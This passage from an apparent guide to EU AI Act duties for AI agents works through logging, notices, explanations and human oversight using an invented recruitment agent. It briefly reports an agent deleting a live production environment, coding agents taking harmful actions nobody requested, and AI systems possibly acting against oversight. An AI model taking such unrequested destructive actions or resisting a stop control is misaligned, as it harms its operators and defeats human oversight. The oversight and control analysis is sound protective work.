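| What each event contains | Size per event | Total for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Codes, times, versions and short results | 2 kB | 0.7 GB |
| The same, with the full text of CVs, reports and prompts | 40 kB | 14 GB |

Both logs fit on a cheap memory stick, so storage is no reason to record less. But at ten seconds per event, a person would need 1,000 hours to read six months of entries, so the log needs fields that software can search.

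The larger problem with full text is privacy. After six months, the log holds the CVs of 18,000 applicants, along with background reports and some requests for sign-language interpreters. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for how long to keep logs. But the minimum covers only retention time, so it doesn't justify recording a whole CV in every event.

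Kaptein and colleagues suggest dividing the log into two parts. The first, which the company would always keep, would hold technical details such as times, versions and decisions, and auditors would have broad access to it. The second would hold the text of CVs and reports under stricter controls, and only people investigating an incident could open it. This limits who can see the text, but the company still holds it.

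Redaction goes further because it removes data altogether, and each removal rules out some checks. The provider can't repeat the scoring without the text of the CV, count errors by age group without applicants' ages, or check for mistaken identity without dates of birth.

The provider can sometimes keep the answer to a check and delete the data behind it. For the identity check, the log could record "match", "different" or "missing" instead of the two dates. A hash of the date would protect the applicant much less, since a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can try them all in a moment. To keep only answers, though, the provider has to know in advance which ones it will need. Rule 4 treated a missing date as a match, so if the provider had stored only the rule's result, event 10 would have shown "no difference" and the log would have held no trace of the mistake.

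## Telling deployers, users and affected people what they need to know

The AI Act entitles applicants to a notice and, on request, an explanation. It gives them no right to read the agent's log, even though the log can show why the agent rejected applicant 1187. The provider gives the employer a manual, and anyone who deals with the agent or sees its output must be able to find out that the agent is an AI or that the output came from one.

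| Who learns something | What they get | Who owes it | Article | Date for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | Instructions for use | Provider | 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| People who deal with the agent | Notice that it is AI | Provider | 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| People who see what it generates | A machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | Provider | 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if it was on the market before August |
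| Staff and their representatives | Notice before use at the workplace | Employer | 26(7) | 2 December 2027 |
| Applicants | Notice that AI makes or assists the decision | Employer | 26(11) | 2 December 2027 |
| Applicants harmed by a decision | An explanation, on request | Employer | 86 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. Recital 40 of the July amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it took effect in August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed, so an applicant rejected today would have difficulty invoking it.

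### Instructions for the employer

Article 13, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Instructions for the recruitment agent might include the following.

| Subject | What the employer reads |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants and sends rejections and invitations; not for decisions about existing staff |
| Accuracy | In a test with 3,000 invented applications, the agent wrongly rejected 7 people |
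| Known risks | Background reports on people with the same name; misuse of the agent to choose staff for redundancy |
| Performance for particular groups | Error rates for applicants over 50 and for holders of foreign degrees |
| Planned changes | How new notes on past hires may alter the ranking |
| Human oversight | How a recruiter can cancel a rejection during the 24 hours before it leaves |
| Upkeep | Expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates |
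| Logs | How to collect all the events of one application and what each code means |

Based on the test in the technical file, a provider could truthfully report an accuracy of about 99.9% per step, but an employer with 3,000 applications a month would learn more from being told to expect about seven wrongful rejections.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so the provider also needs to write them so that someone can check whether a deployer followed them. For example, the provider could tell an employer that "a recruiter must open every rejection before it is sent" rather than "use with appropriate supervision", which is too vague to check. The employer can then also see how much work to expect.

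Article 13 requires the provider to supply a good manual and to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output. A recruiter who sees only a score of 48 can't interpret it. The screen would also need to show the cut-off of 62, the earlier score of 71 and the report that came between the two scores.

Instructions for agents are hard to make both concise and complete. An agent with five tools, several permissions and a memory can behave in many ways as these interact, and the provider may not have all the facts about the model it bought. The instructions can also become wrong if the employer's IT department connects a sixth tool. The provider can at least list the tools and permissions it tested and state that its accuracy figures apply only to those.

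### The Commission's guidelines and the marking code

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the most detailed guidance on Article 50. They aren't binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. The Commission released the text on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. It had by then approved only the content, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers translations.

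The guidelines explicitly cover agents. An agent must identify itself if it can interact with the people who instruct it or with others it encounters during a task, for example while making a booking or handling correspondence. A single exchange counts as an interaction. A rejection sent from a no-reply address probably counts too, even though the applicant can't answer it, because it responds to an application the applicant sent to the agent. The European Commission gives an AI label at the top of an agent's email as one example of a suitable notice.

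The Commission says notice is unnecessary only if there is almost no doubt that AI is being used. The provider can't rely on this exception for applicants, who are members of the public and may well expect a recruiter to write to them. Trained recruiters who use the agent at work probably need no notice. The Commission also says the duty still applies when human review is merely possible, so holding a rejection for 24 hours makes no difference. The notice is unnecessary if a recruiter properly reviews the email and sends it as the applicant's main contact.

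The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers text, images, audio and video that people will perceive. The agent's rejection emails need a mark, but its intermediate reasoning, web requests and messages that only machines read do not. A fixed template with the applicant's name inserted probably needs no mark, because the agent would be reproducing existing text, but it would still need the notice.

The extension for older systems expired on 2 December 2026, and it never covered the notice.

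Providers can follow a voluntary code as one way to comply with the marking duty. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. According to Faegre Drinker, the code generally requires providers to use several layers of machine-readable marks. Multiple layers are useful for emails, because a mark in the header disappears when someone copies the text into another document. A watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, can survive copying but is hard to detect when the text is only a few sentences long.

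The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Authorities will therefore concentrate on whether signatories follow it. The Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code. But the code covers only marking and labelling content, so a signatory must still show separately that its agent tells people it is AI.

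### A notice for applicants

The employer can combine its own notice under Article 26(11) with the one that the provider must build into the agent. It might put this text directly above the button that submits an application:

> An AI system will assess your application. It compares your CV with the job requirements, may order a background check, and gives you a score. It can reject you or invite you to an interview without a recruiter's approval. It also writes our emails to you. You can write to this address to ask us to explain its part in the decision.

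Each email would then begin: "An AI system wrote and sent this message for Example Ltd."

Article 26(11) requires deployers only to tell applicants that they are subject to the system. Recital 93 adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision it makes and the right to an explanation. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but applicants are unlikely to ask for an explanation if they don't know they have a right to one.

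Several common alternatives would be inadequate:

- A paragraph in the terms and conditions, because the Commission requires the notice where the interaction takes place.
- "This website uses AI", which doesn't tell applicants what the AI does with their applications.
- A message from "Anna, your hiring assistant", since both the name and the word "assistant" could describe a person.
- A machine-readable mark alone, which applicants can't see.
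- An AI symbol without a text description, if a blind applicant's screen reader can't read it.

Article 50 also requires the notice to be given no later than the first interaction. Article 26(11) sets no deadline, but people told about the system only when they are rejected would have no chance to ask questions or withdraw before it assessed them.

If the employer also uses the agent for job applications from its own staff, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts doing so. External applicants are usually the larger group, but they have no representatives to negotiate for them.

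### Explaining the rejection

Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

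The wording assumes that the deployer takes a decision based on the system's output, which doesn't fit well when an agent sends rejections itself. An employer could argue that it never took a decision. Applicants would then have fewer rights the less a recruiter was involved, so the more sensible reading is that the employer decides through the agent it has authorised.

Suppose applicant 1187 asks for an explanation. The employer, with the provider's help, repeats the scoring ten times with the background report and ten times without it. It could then write:

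> An AI system rejected your application on 15 March 2028. No recruiter reviewed it first. The system gave your application 71 points, above the 62 needed to continue. It then read a background report that mentioned a dismissal for misconduct, and lowered your score to 48. When we repeated the scoring, you passed every time without the report and failed every time with it. The report contained no date of birth, and our system should not have accepted it as yours without confirming your identity. We are checking whether it is about someone else. A recruiter will now reassess your application.

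The letter omits the year of the dismissal and the name of the employer concerned. If the report is about someone else with the applicant's name, those details are that person's data, and the applicant doesn't need them to understand what went wrong.

The letter covers only a few of the 20 recorded steps. A useful rule is to include a step if a different result there would have changed the outcome, or if a safeguard failed. Opening the CV and updating the database can be left out. The missing date of birth should be included because it gives the applicant something to challenge.

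Sending the entire log would be a poor explanation, because the applicant would have to find the important step among 20 entries full of codes. Some shorter answers would be worse:

- "Other candidates matched our requirements more closely" conceals the role of the AI and the report.
- "Our system uses a language model that considers many factors" describes the technology and would fit every applicant.
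- "AI supported our recruiters" is false, because no recruiter opened the application.
- "You lack experience with payroll software" repeats the agent's stated reason, which the log contradicts.

Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be, so courts will probably have to decide. It also sets no deadline for requesting one, so a request may arrive after the employer has deleted the log.

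### Agents that write to strangers and to each other

An applicant might also ask a general assistant to request feedback from the employer, and the assistant might email a recruiter who has never dealt with it. The applicant has no duties as a deployer because the use is private, but the assistant's provider must still ensure that the recruiter learns an AI is writing.

The provider can't know in advance whom every user will contact, so the European Commission says the agent should be designed to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. An instruction such as "write as if you were me" shouldn't stop it from doing so. But if the assistant only drafts the email and the applicant sends it, Article 50(1) requires no notice, even though the recruiter may receive the same words as if the assistant had sent it.

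The Commission also wants agents to disclose who they are acting for. This is useful to a recruiter, for example, who needs to know whose application an email is about. However, Article 50(1) requires only notice that people are dealing with AI, so a court might find that the guidelines go further than the law. Disclosure could also be unwelcome to someone who wants an agent to ask about salaries without their current employer finding out that they are looking for a job. Any agent can type a name in an email, so the name alone proves little, and the Commission mentions digital identity wallets as a way to verify an agent's identity and authority.

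An applicant may never learn that AI made the decision if their own assistant reads the employer's email for them. Even if the recruitment agent includes a perfect notice, the assistant may summarise the message as "They have decided not to continue." The email still needs its notice and mark because its intended reader is a person, even if software opens it first. On the Commission's reading, the assistant must also disclose that it is an AI at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output. That doesn't clearly require it to pass on the employer's notice, but a careful provider would make it do so.

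Neither duty applies when agents exchange messages only with each other, for example to find a free hour for an interview, and no person is meant to read the messages. The applicant needs to know the interview time, but probably not how the agents agreed on it.

### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers publish about 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that was open to the public, could act with little supervision and could be used without programming. Each also had to meet a test of importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. The sample contains 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks.

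The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, using public material up to 31 December 2025. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the results, but only four of them gave substantive comments.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| All safety information | Nothing public for 135 of 240 entries |
| Internal safety results | 25 of 30 agents disclose none |
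| Testing by outsiders | No information for 23 agents |
| Safety document about the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 agents |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 agents |
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | No documented behaviour for 21 agents |
| Watermarks on generated media | 3 agents |

Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety subjects. The count of four agent-specific documents is slightly uncertain, because a case study in the same paper mentions only two.

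Website operators often can't recognise these agents either. Six of the agents send much the same identifying information as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. An employer might therefore be unable to tell whether an applicant or the applicant's agent filled in an online application form.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had published and did not test the agents' behaviour. Their claim that most agents don't disclose that they are AI therefore goes further than their evidence, since an agent may identify itself even if no public document mentions it. The sample also excludes specialised recruitment agents and dates from before Article 50 applied, so it can't show how many companies comply now.

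If a provider publishes no safety information, that is especially weak evidence that it has breached Article 13, because it owes its instructions to customers and can give them a thorough manual without publishing anything about safety. A company can also publish an impressive safety report on its model without telling an employer how the agent handles people who share a name.

Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with AI. Under Article 50(1), the provider must build this notice into the agent, whoever uses it. A platform that sells a ready-made agent and leaves the notice to its customers would therefore have difficulty complying. If a customer develops its own agent on the platform and puts it into service under its own name, the customer becomes the provider and the duty falls on it instead.

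## Giving people the power to oversee and stop the system

Instructions for cancelling a rejection are of little use if no recruiter has the time or permission to follow them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them. The recruitment agent held applicant 1187's rejection for 24 hours, which gave the employer a chance to cancel it, but no recruiter opened the rejection.

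The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it has stood since July 2026, requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The 24-hour hold is a built-in measure. A rule that a recruiter must open every held rejection is a measure for the employer, and the hold achieves nothing without it.

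### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the system must understand what it can and can't do well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. A recruiter, for example, needs to know that the agent matches background reports to applicants by name and date of birth, but not how a language model works. This knowledge can go out of date because the agent's notes on past hires change its rankings. A recruiter who learned how it ranks applicants in January may misjudge it in June. The provider could send the employer a monthly summary of which kinds of applicants now score higher or lower than before.

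Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This is a modest requirement, since a recruiter can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Screen design can do more, for example by showing the CV first and the score only after the recruiter has noted an opinion. At present, a rejection email goes out after 24 hours unless someone cancels it, so the agent's decision takes effect even if no recruiter looks at it. If the email were held until a recruiter released it, inattention would only cause a delay.

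Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, which takes both information and time. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), published by an American non-profit institute, describes an invented housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move anyone up or down, but she has hardly any basis for doing so. She sees a one-line reason beside each name but not what the ranking left out or how the tool produced its reasons, and she has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each.

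In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter could take an unusual application out of the agent's queue and assess it by hand, correct a score, or withdraw a rejection. Withdrawing a rejection is the hardest of these, because the agent has also changed the applicant's status and may have given the last interview slot to someone else. An "undo" button would have to handle these changes too, and it still couldn't help an applicant who had accepted another job in the meantime.

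Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". It isn't obvious what a safe state would be for an agent halfway through 20 steps.

The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow a provider to offer fewer controls on a less dangerous system. The provider of an agent that rejects people without anyone's approval should have little room to rely on them. But the provider of a recruitment system carries out its own conformity assessment, so it is the first to judge how much control is proportionate.

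### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, or if the two faces are so alike that they would mislead anyone.

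The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception can therefore remove the second check in cases where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

The recruitment agent's mix-up of two people with the same name resembles a false match, but the agent compares names and dates rather than biometrics. The employer could still adopt the rule for the few cases where it would help, by having two recruiters separately confirm that a damaging background report is about the right person.

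### The people whom the deployer must assign

Article 26(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendment left this sentence unchanged. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

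The article doesn't define any of these qualities. For someone overseeing the recruitment agent, competence would presumably mean the ability to judge an application without the agent's help, and training would cover the agent's known errors. A recruiter with authority can cancel a rejection without first asking a manager. Support would include access to the log and, above all, enough time to oversee the agent.

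The IAPP has found that companies asked about this duty often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can identify the head of recruitment, but it doesn't show that anyone reads the agent's rejections or has the authority to cancel them.

In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the overseer should be. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff and now pay them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. They may know the work better than anyone, but contractors who depend on renewal may hesitate to overrule a system that management has just bought. McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Overseeing decisions about applicants is a different job, but a recruiter with too many files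 could be tempted to do the same. If a recruiter asks a chatbot whether to approve each rejection, the employer no longer has the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

### Ways to arrange oversight

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a particular arrangement for human oversight. The strictest is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. This makes sense for a new agent, or for one that takes only a few steps a day, but it is much harder to sustain with a busy agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

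The employer could instead require approval only for actions that are consequential or hard to undo. The recruitment agent would read CVs and calculate scores by itself, but would wait for a recruiter's approval before ordering a background check or sending a rejection. The action inventory is a good starting point for choosing which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets a coding agent work without approvals except when it reviews other people's code on his behalf. He checks each of those reviews himself because it affects another team. Requiring approval only for some actions can miss errors made much earlier. For example, a report on the wrong person may make a rejection look well founded to the recruiter.

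Under supervision with alarms, the agent works alone until something unusual happens. A program might alert the recruiter if rejections double within a day, if the background-check service returns many reports without a date of birth, or if applicants over 50 start scoring lower. Alarms can reveal patterns that nobody could see in a single file. But they work only if someone anticipated the problem, and people soon ignore an alarm that is usually false.

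A program can also decide whether to permit each action, block it or send it to a person. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that Article 14 can't work for agents without such decisions. It proposes that the program report the uncertainty in each risk estimate. For instance, an action with a risk score of 0.4 clearly needs a person's review if the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, but the need is less clear if the value probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45.

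In the discussion below the post, Remy Wehrung objected that the more basic question is why the agent received its permissions, and warned that checking everything amounts to permanent suspicion. Wehrung pointed out that banks don't review their employees' every keystroke. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for such checks, replied that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass a small fraction to people. The two positions are compatible. If the provider removes background reports from the ranking, nobody has to watch for reports on the wrong person, and a program can still check the remaining actions. But Article 14 doesn't mention decisions on individual actions, so the post goes too far in treating them as legally required.

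Reviewing a sample takes less work. A recruiter checks a random selection of applications the agent has already handled for mistakes. Random selection gives a fair estimate of how often the agent errs, but the review comes too late for the applicants affected unless the agent's emails are still on hold.

Automatic limits, such as the cap of 200 rejections a day, work at all hours without fatigue. They can't replace the overseer, because Article 14 requires that natural persons can oversee the system, but they can reduce the number of things a person has to watch. They can also trigger a request for human help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a program that checks each of the coding agent's tool calls and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session,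 the agent has to ask the user for approval again. Someone also has to adjust the limits whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### What each arrangement costs

The recruitment agent handles 3,000 applications a month in about 60,000 steps. A full-time recruiter works about 160 hours a month.

| What recruiters review | Calculation | Hours a month | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 60,000 × 10 seconds | 167 | How the steps fit together; the contents of long documents |
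| Every outcome | 3,000 × 3 minutes | 150 | Most of the steps that led to the outcome |
| Borderline cases | 300 × 10 minutes | 50 | The other 2,700 applications |
| A random sample | 300 × 3 minutes | 15 | The other 2,700 applications |

Approving every step is more work than one full-time employee can do, and the review is still superficial. Ten seconds is enough to approve opening a calendar, but not to read a background report and compare it with a CV. When the agent checked applicant 1187's identity, the result was "no difference found", and a recruiter who saw only that line would almost certainly have approved the step.

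Reviewing every outcome takes almost as much time, but it gives the recruiter three minutes to look at each application as a whole. If the screen shows that the score fell from 71 to 48 after a report without a date of birth, an attentive recruiter has a good chance of stopping the rejection. The job is still monotonous, and 150 applications a day take up seven and a half hours of an eight-hour day.

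Reviewing only borderline cases saves two thirds of that time, but it would have missed applicant 1187. If "borderline" means within five points of the cut-off of 62, the recruiter sees only scores from 57 to 67, and both of the applicant's scores lie outside that range. A serious error can move a score far from the cut-off, so some of the worst mistakes look like clear-cut cases. The employer would do better to select files by what happened during the run, for example by reviewing every application that fell below the cut-off because of new information or had missing identity details.

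Random samples have the opposite weakness, because they include all kinds of cases but are unlikely to contain a rare one. If the agent wrongly rejects seven people a month, as it did in the test described in its technical file, a sample of 300 has about a 52% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁷), and the recruiter must then recognise the mistake. The same sample would contain about six examples of an error that affects one application in 50.

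Reviewing 300 selected cases and 300 random ones would take 65 hours, less than half the time needed to review every outcome. The employer may not be allowed to use this arrangement for rejections, because the GDPR separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means. None of the arrangements in the table would reliably reveal that the agent treats a group of applicants unfairly, so the employer would need an alarm to detect that.

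These calculations also assume that recruiters notice the mistakes in front of them.

### Whether reviewers correct biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a large experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they paid back money entrusted to them. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do.

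In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They saw details such as age, education, gender, nationality and an interview score, and earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. One group of 460 decided alone. A second group of 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

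The professionals followed the AI much less than one might expect. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more money by following either AI every time.

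Even a small influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men. The discriminatory AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The human reviewers therefore let through some of the AI's discrimination and added some of their own.

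The discriminatory hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, so checking accuracy alone would have led the participants to pick the discriminatory one.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's choices followed the AI's bias. Participants picked three of five candidates for an interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Each participant made one selection without AI and others with AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

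The difference between the two experiments may come from the tasks. When four candidates are equally good, following the AI saves effort without leading to a worse choice. The Joint Research Centre's participants had money at stake and saw the AI's grade for each characteristic, which gave them more reasons to disagree. Neither task closely matches reviewing the recruitment agent's work, where the recruiter sees one applicant the agent has already decided to reject. But human review did not reliably remove the bias in either experiment.

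In follow-up interviews with 13 participants in the experiment in Italy and Germany, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so giving recruiters formal authority may not be enough. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends treating oversight as a system that combines technical measures, training and monitoring of results. It also proposes showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The employer could do this with a monthly list of the rejections each recruiter cancelled, broken down by applicant group.

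### How often people approve without looking

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands. More tellingly, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts a larger task. They evidently read the plans, although they may reject one because they dislike the approach and not because it is dangerous.

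To get stronger evidence, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
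| Automatic check | 937 | 89% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check would have let through. They also became less attentive, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The recruitment agent would reach 50 requests after two and a half applications.

Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers had none of their own data at risk, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But even if those developers stopped three times as many commands as the testers did, the automatic check would still stop about twice as many as the developers.

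The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker because people may choose manual approval for riskier work and because a model graded the sessions.

Recruiters who approved the agent's steps one by one might do even worse than the testers, because a background report on the wrong person looks like any other report, whereas someone who reads a dangerous command can see the danger. Judging by the figures on plans, it would be better to show the recruiter one complete decision per application, with the evidence for it, instead of 20 separate requests.

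Employers also need to prevent people from switching off oversight. In the same data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A developer at home is free to do this, but a recruiter who did so would disable the oversight their employer had set up to meet its legal duty.

### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

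Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, drew a more radical conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe to use and by letting agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green wanted agencies that plan to adopt an algorithm to first justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works.

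A practitioner interviewed in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* shares this concern, complaining that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once someone looks over its results.

One reply is that the AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 particularly targets risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. A provider can't leave a known fault in the system just because a recruiter might notice it. The Act also acknowledges automation bias, and Article 26(2) at least requires deployers to choose competent overseers. The policies Green examined also concerned governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid, although an applicant who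 needs a job may not feel much freer.

These replies work only if the provider doesn't overestimate what oversight contributes. For example, the provider of the recruitment agent might accept seven wrongful rejections a month because recruiters review every rejection. If the recruiters were no better than the testers in the coding study, they would stop only one of the seven.

Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the Act, and the employer could meet it with a simple test. Each month it could mix 40 invented applications into the recruiters' queue, each containing a mistake such as a report on another person, and count how many wrongful rejections the recruiters reverse. If they reverse 34, the oversight works reasonably well, but if they reverse only six, the employer should change the arrangement or stop counting it as a safeguard. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to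 measure this, but it does require oversight to be effective, so an authority would have good reason to ask for such figures.

### What a stop button can do

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, criticise Article 14 for assuming that a system is easy to halt. An agent that places orders or makes payments may act faster than anyone can follow, its actions may be impossible to undo, and there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. They cite an incident from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage at the company's cloud service. They also argue that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, although real control of agents depends on technical infrastructure such as automated logging and anomaly detection.

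The recruitment agent's provider has to decide in advance what the stop button does besides halting the model. On 14 March, the agent wrote applicant 1187's rejection and left it in the mailbox to be sent the next morning. If a recruiter had halted only the model that afternoon, the email would still have gone out. To reach a safe state, the stop procedure also has to freeze held emails, cancel open orders for background checks, mark unfinished applications as "on hold" and preserve the log. If the recruiter had pressed the button in the second between the agent sending the email and updating the database, the applicant would have received a rejection while the database still listed the application as open. The procedure therefore also needs to list the actions the agent had begun but not finished. AI systems may also act against oversight, so the stop control should work without the agent's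 cooperation.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires only proportionate measures and lets providers build them into the system. A provider can therefore add technical limits that help a stop button work. Holding a rejection for 24 hours gives a recruiter a day to reverse an otherwise irreversible action. Denying the agent permission to delete records prevents losses that the recruiter would have to reverse. The article also lists stopping the system and reversing its output as separate abilities, so it doesn't rely on the stop button to undo everything. Article 12 also requires logging, which Gardhouse and Oueslati consider essential.

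This answers much of the criticism for the recruitment agent, because an applicant can wait a day for an email. It is less convincing for an agent whose users need it to act immediately and irreversibly. If an agent pays suppliers by instant transfer, a delay defeats the purpose, and the provider can only limit the damage. With a cap of €500 per payment and €5,000 a day, the agent can lose at most €5,000 before a person checks the account the next morning. Providers also can't tell from the wording on proportionality how low such a cap should be. Gardhouse and Oueslati want harmonised standards to specify how autonomous agents can meet the oversight duty, ideally before it takes effect. That looks unlikely, because the draft standard once meant to cover oversight now covers only logging.

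On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group published a non-binding joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that lower-risk applications may progress faster, but they want more rigorous tests, closer human supervision and working safeguards wherever a deployment is "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse". Because any one of these conditions is enough, strict oversight would extend to agents that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk. The agent that pays suppliers is an example, since Annex III doesn't list payments but an instant transfer is hard to reverse.

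The statement also aims to protect human agency, and DG Humana raises the question of whose agency. Article 14 gives powers to the overseer but none to the person the system assesses. Applicant 1187 was the only person who could have recognised at once that the report was about someone else, but had no way to stop the rejection. The employer could change this by showing applicants any damaging report during the 24-hour hold and letting them ask for a recruiter. If 100 applicants a month asked for one and each case took ten minutes, recruiters would have about 17 more hours of work a month.

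## Monitoring a system after release and deciding when it must be assessed again

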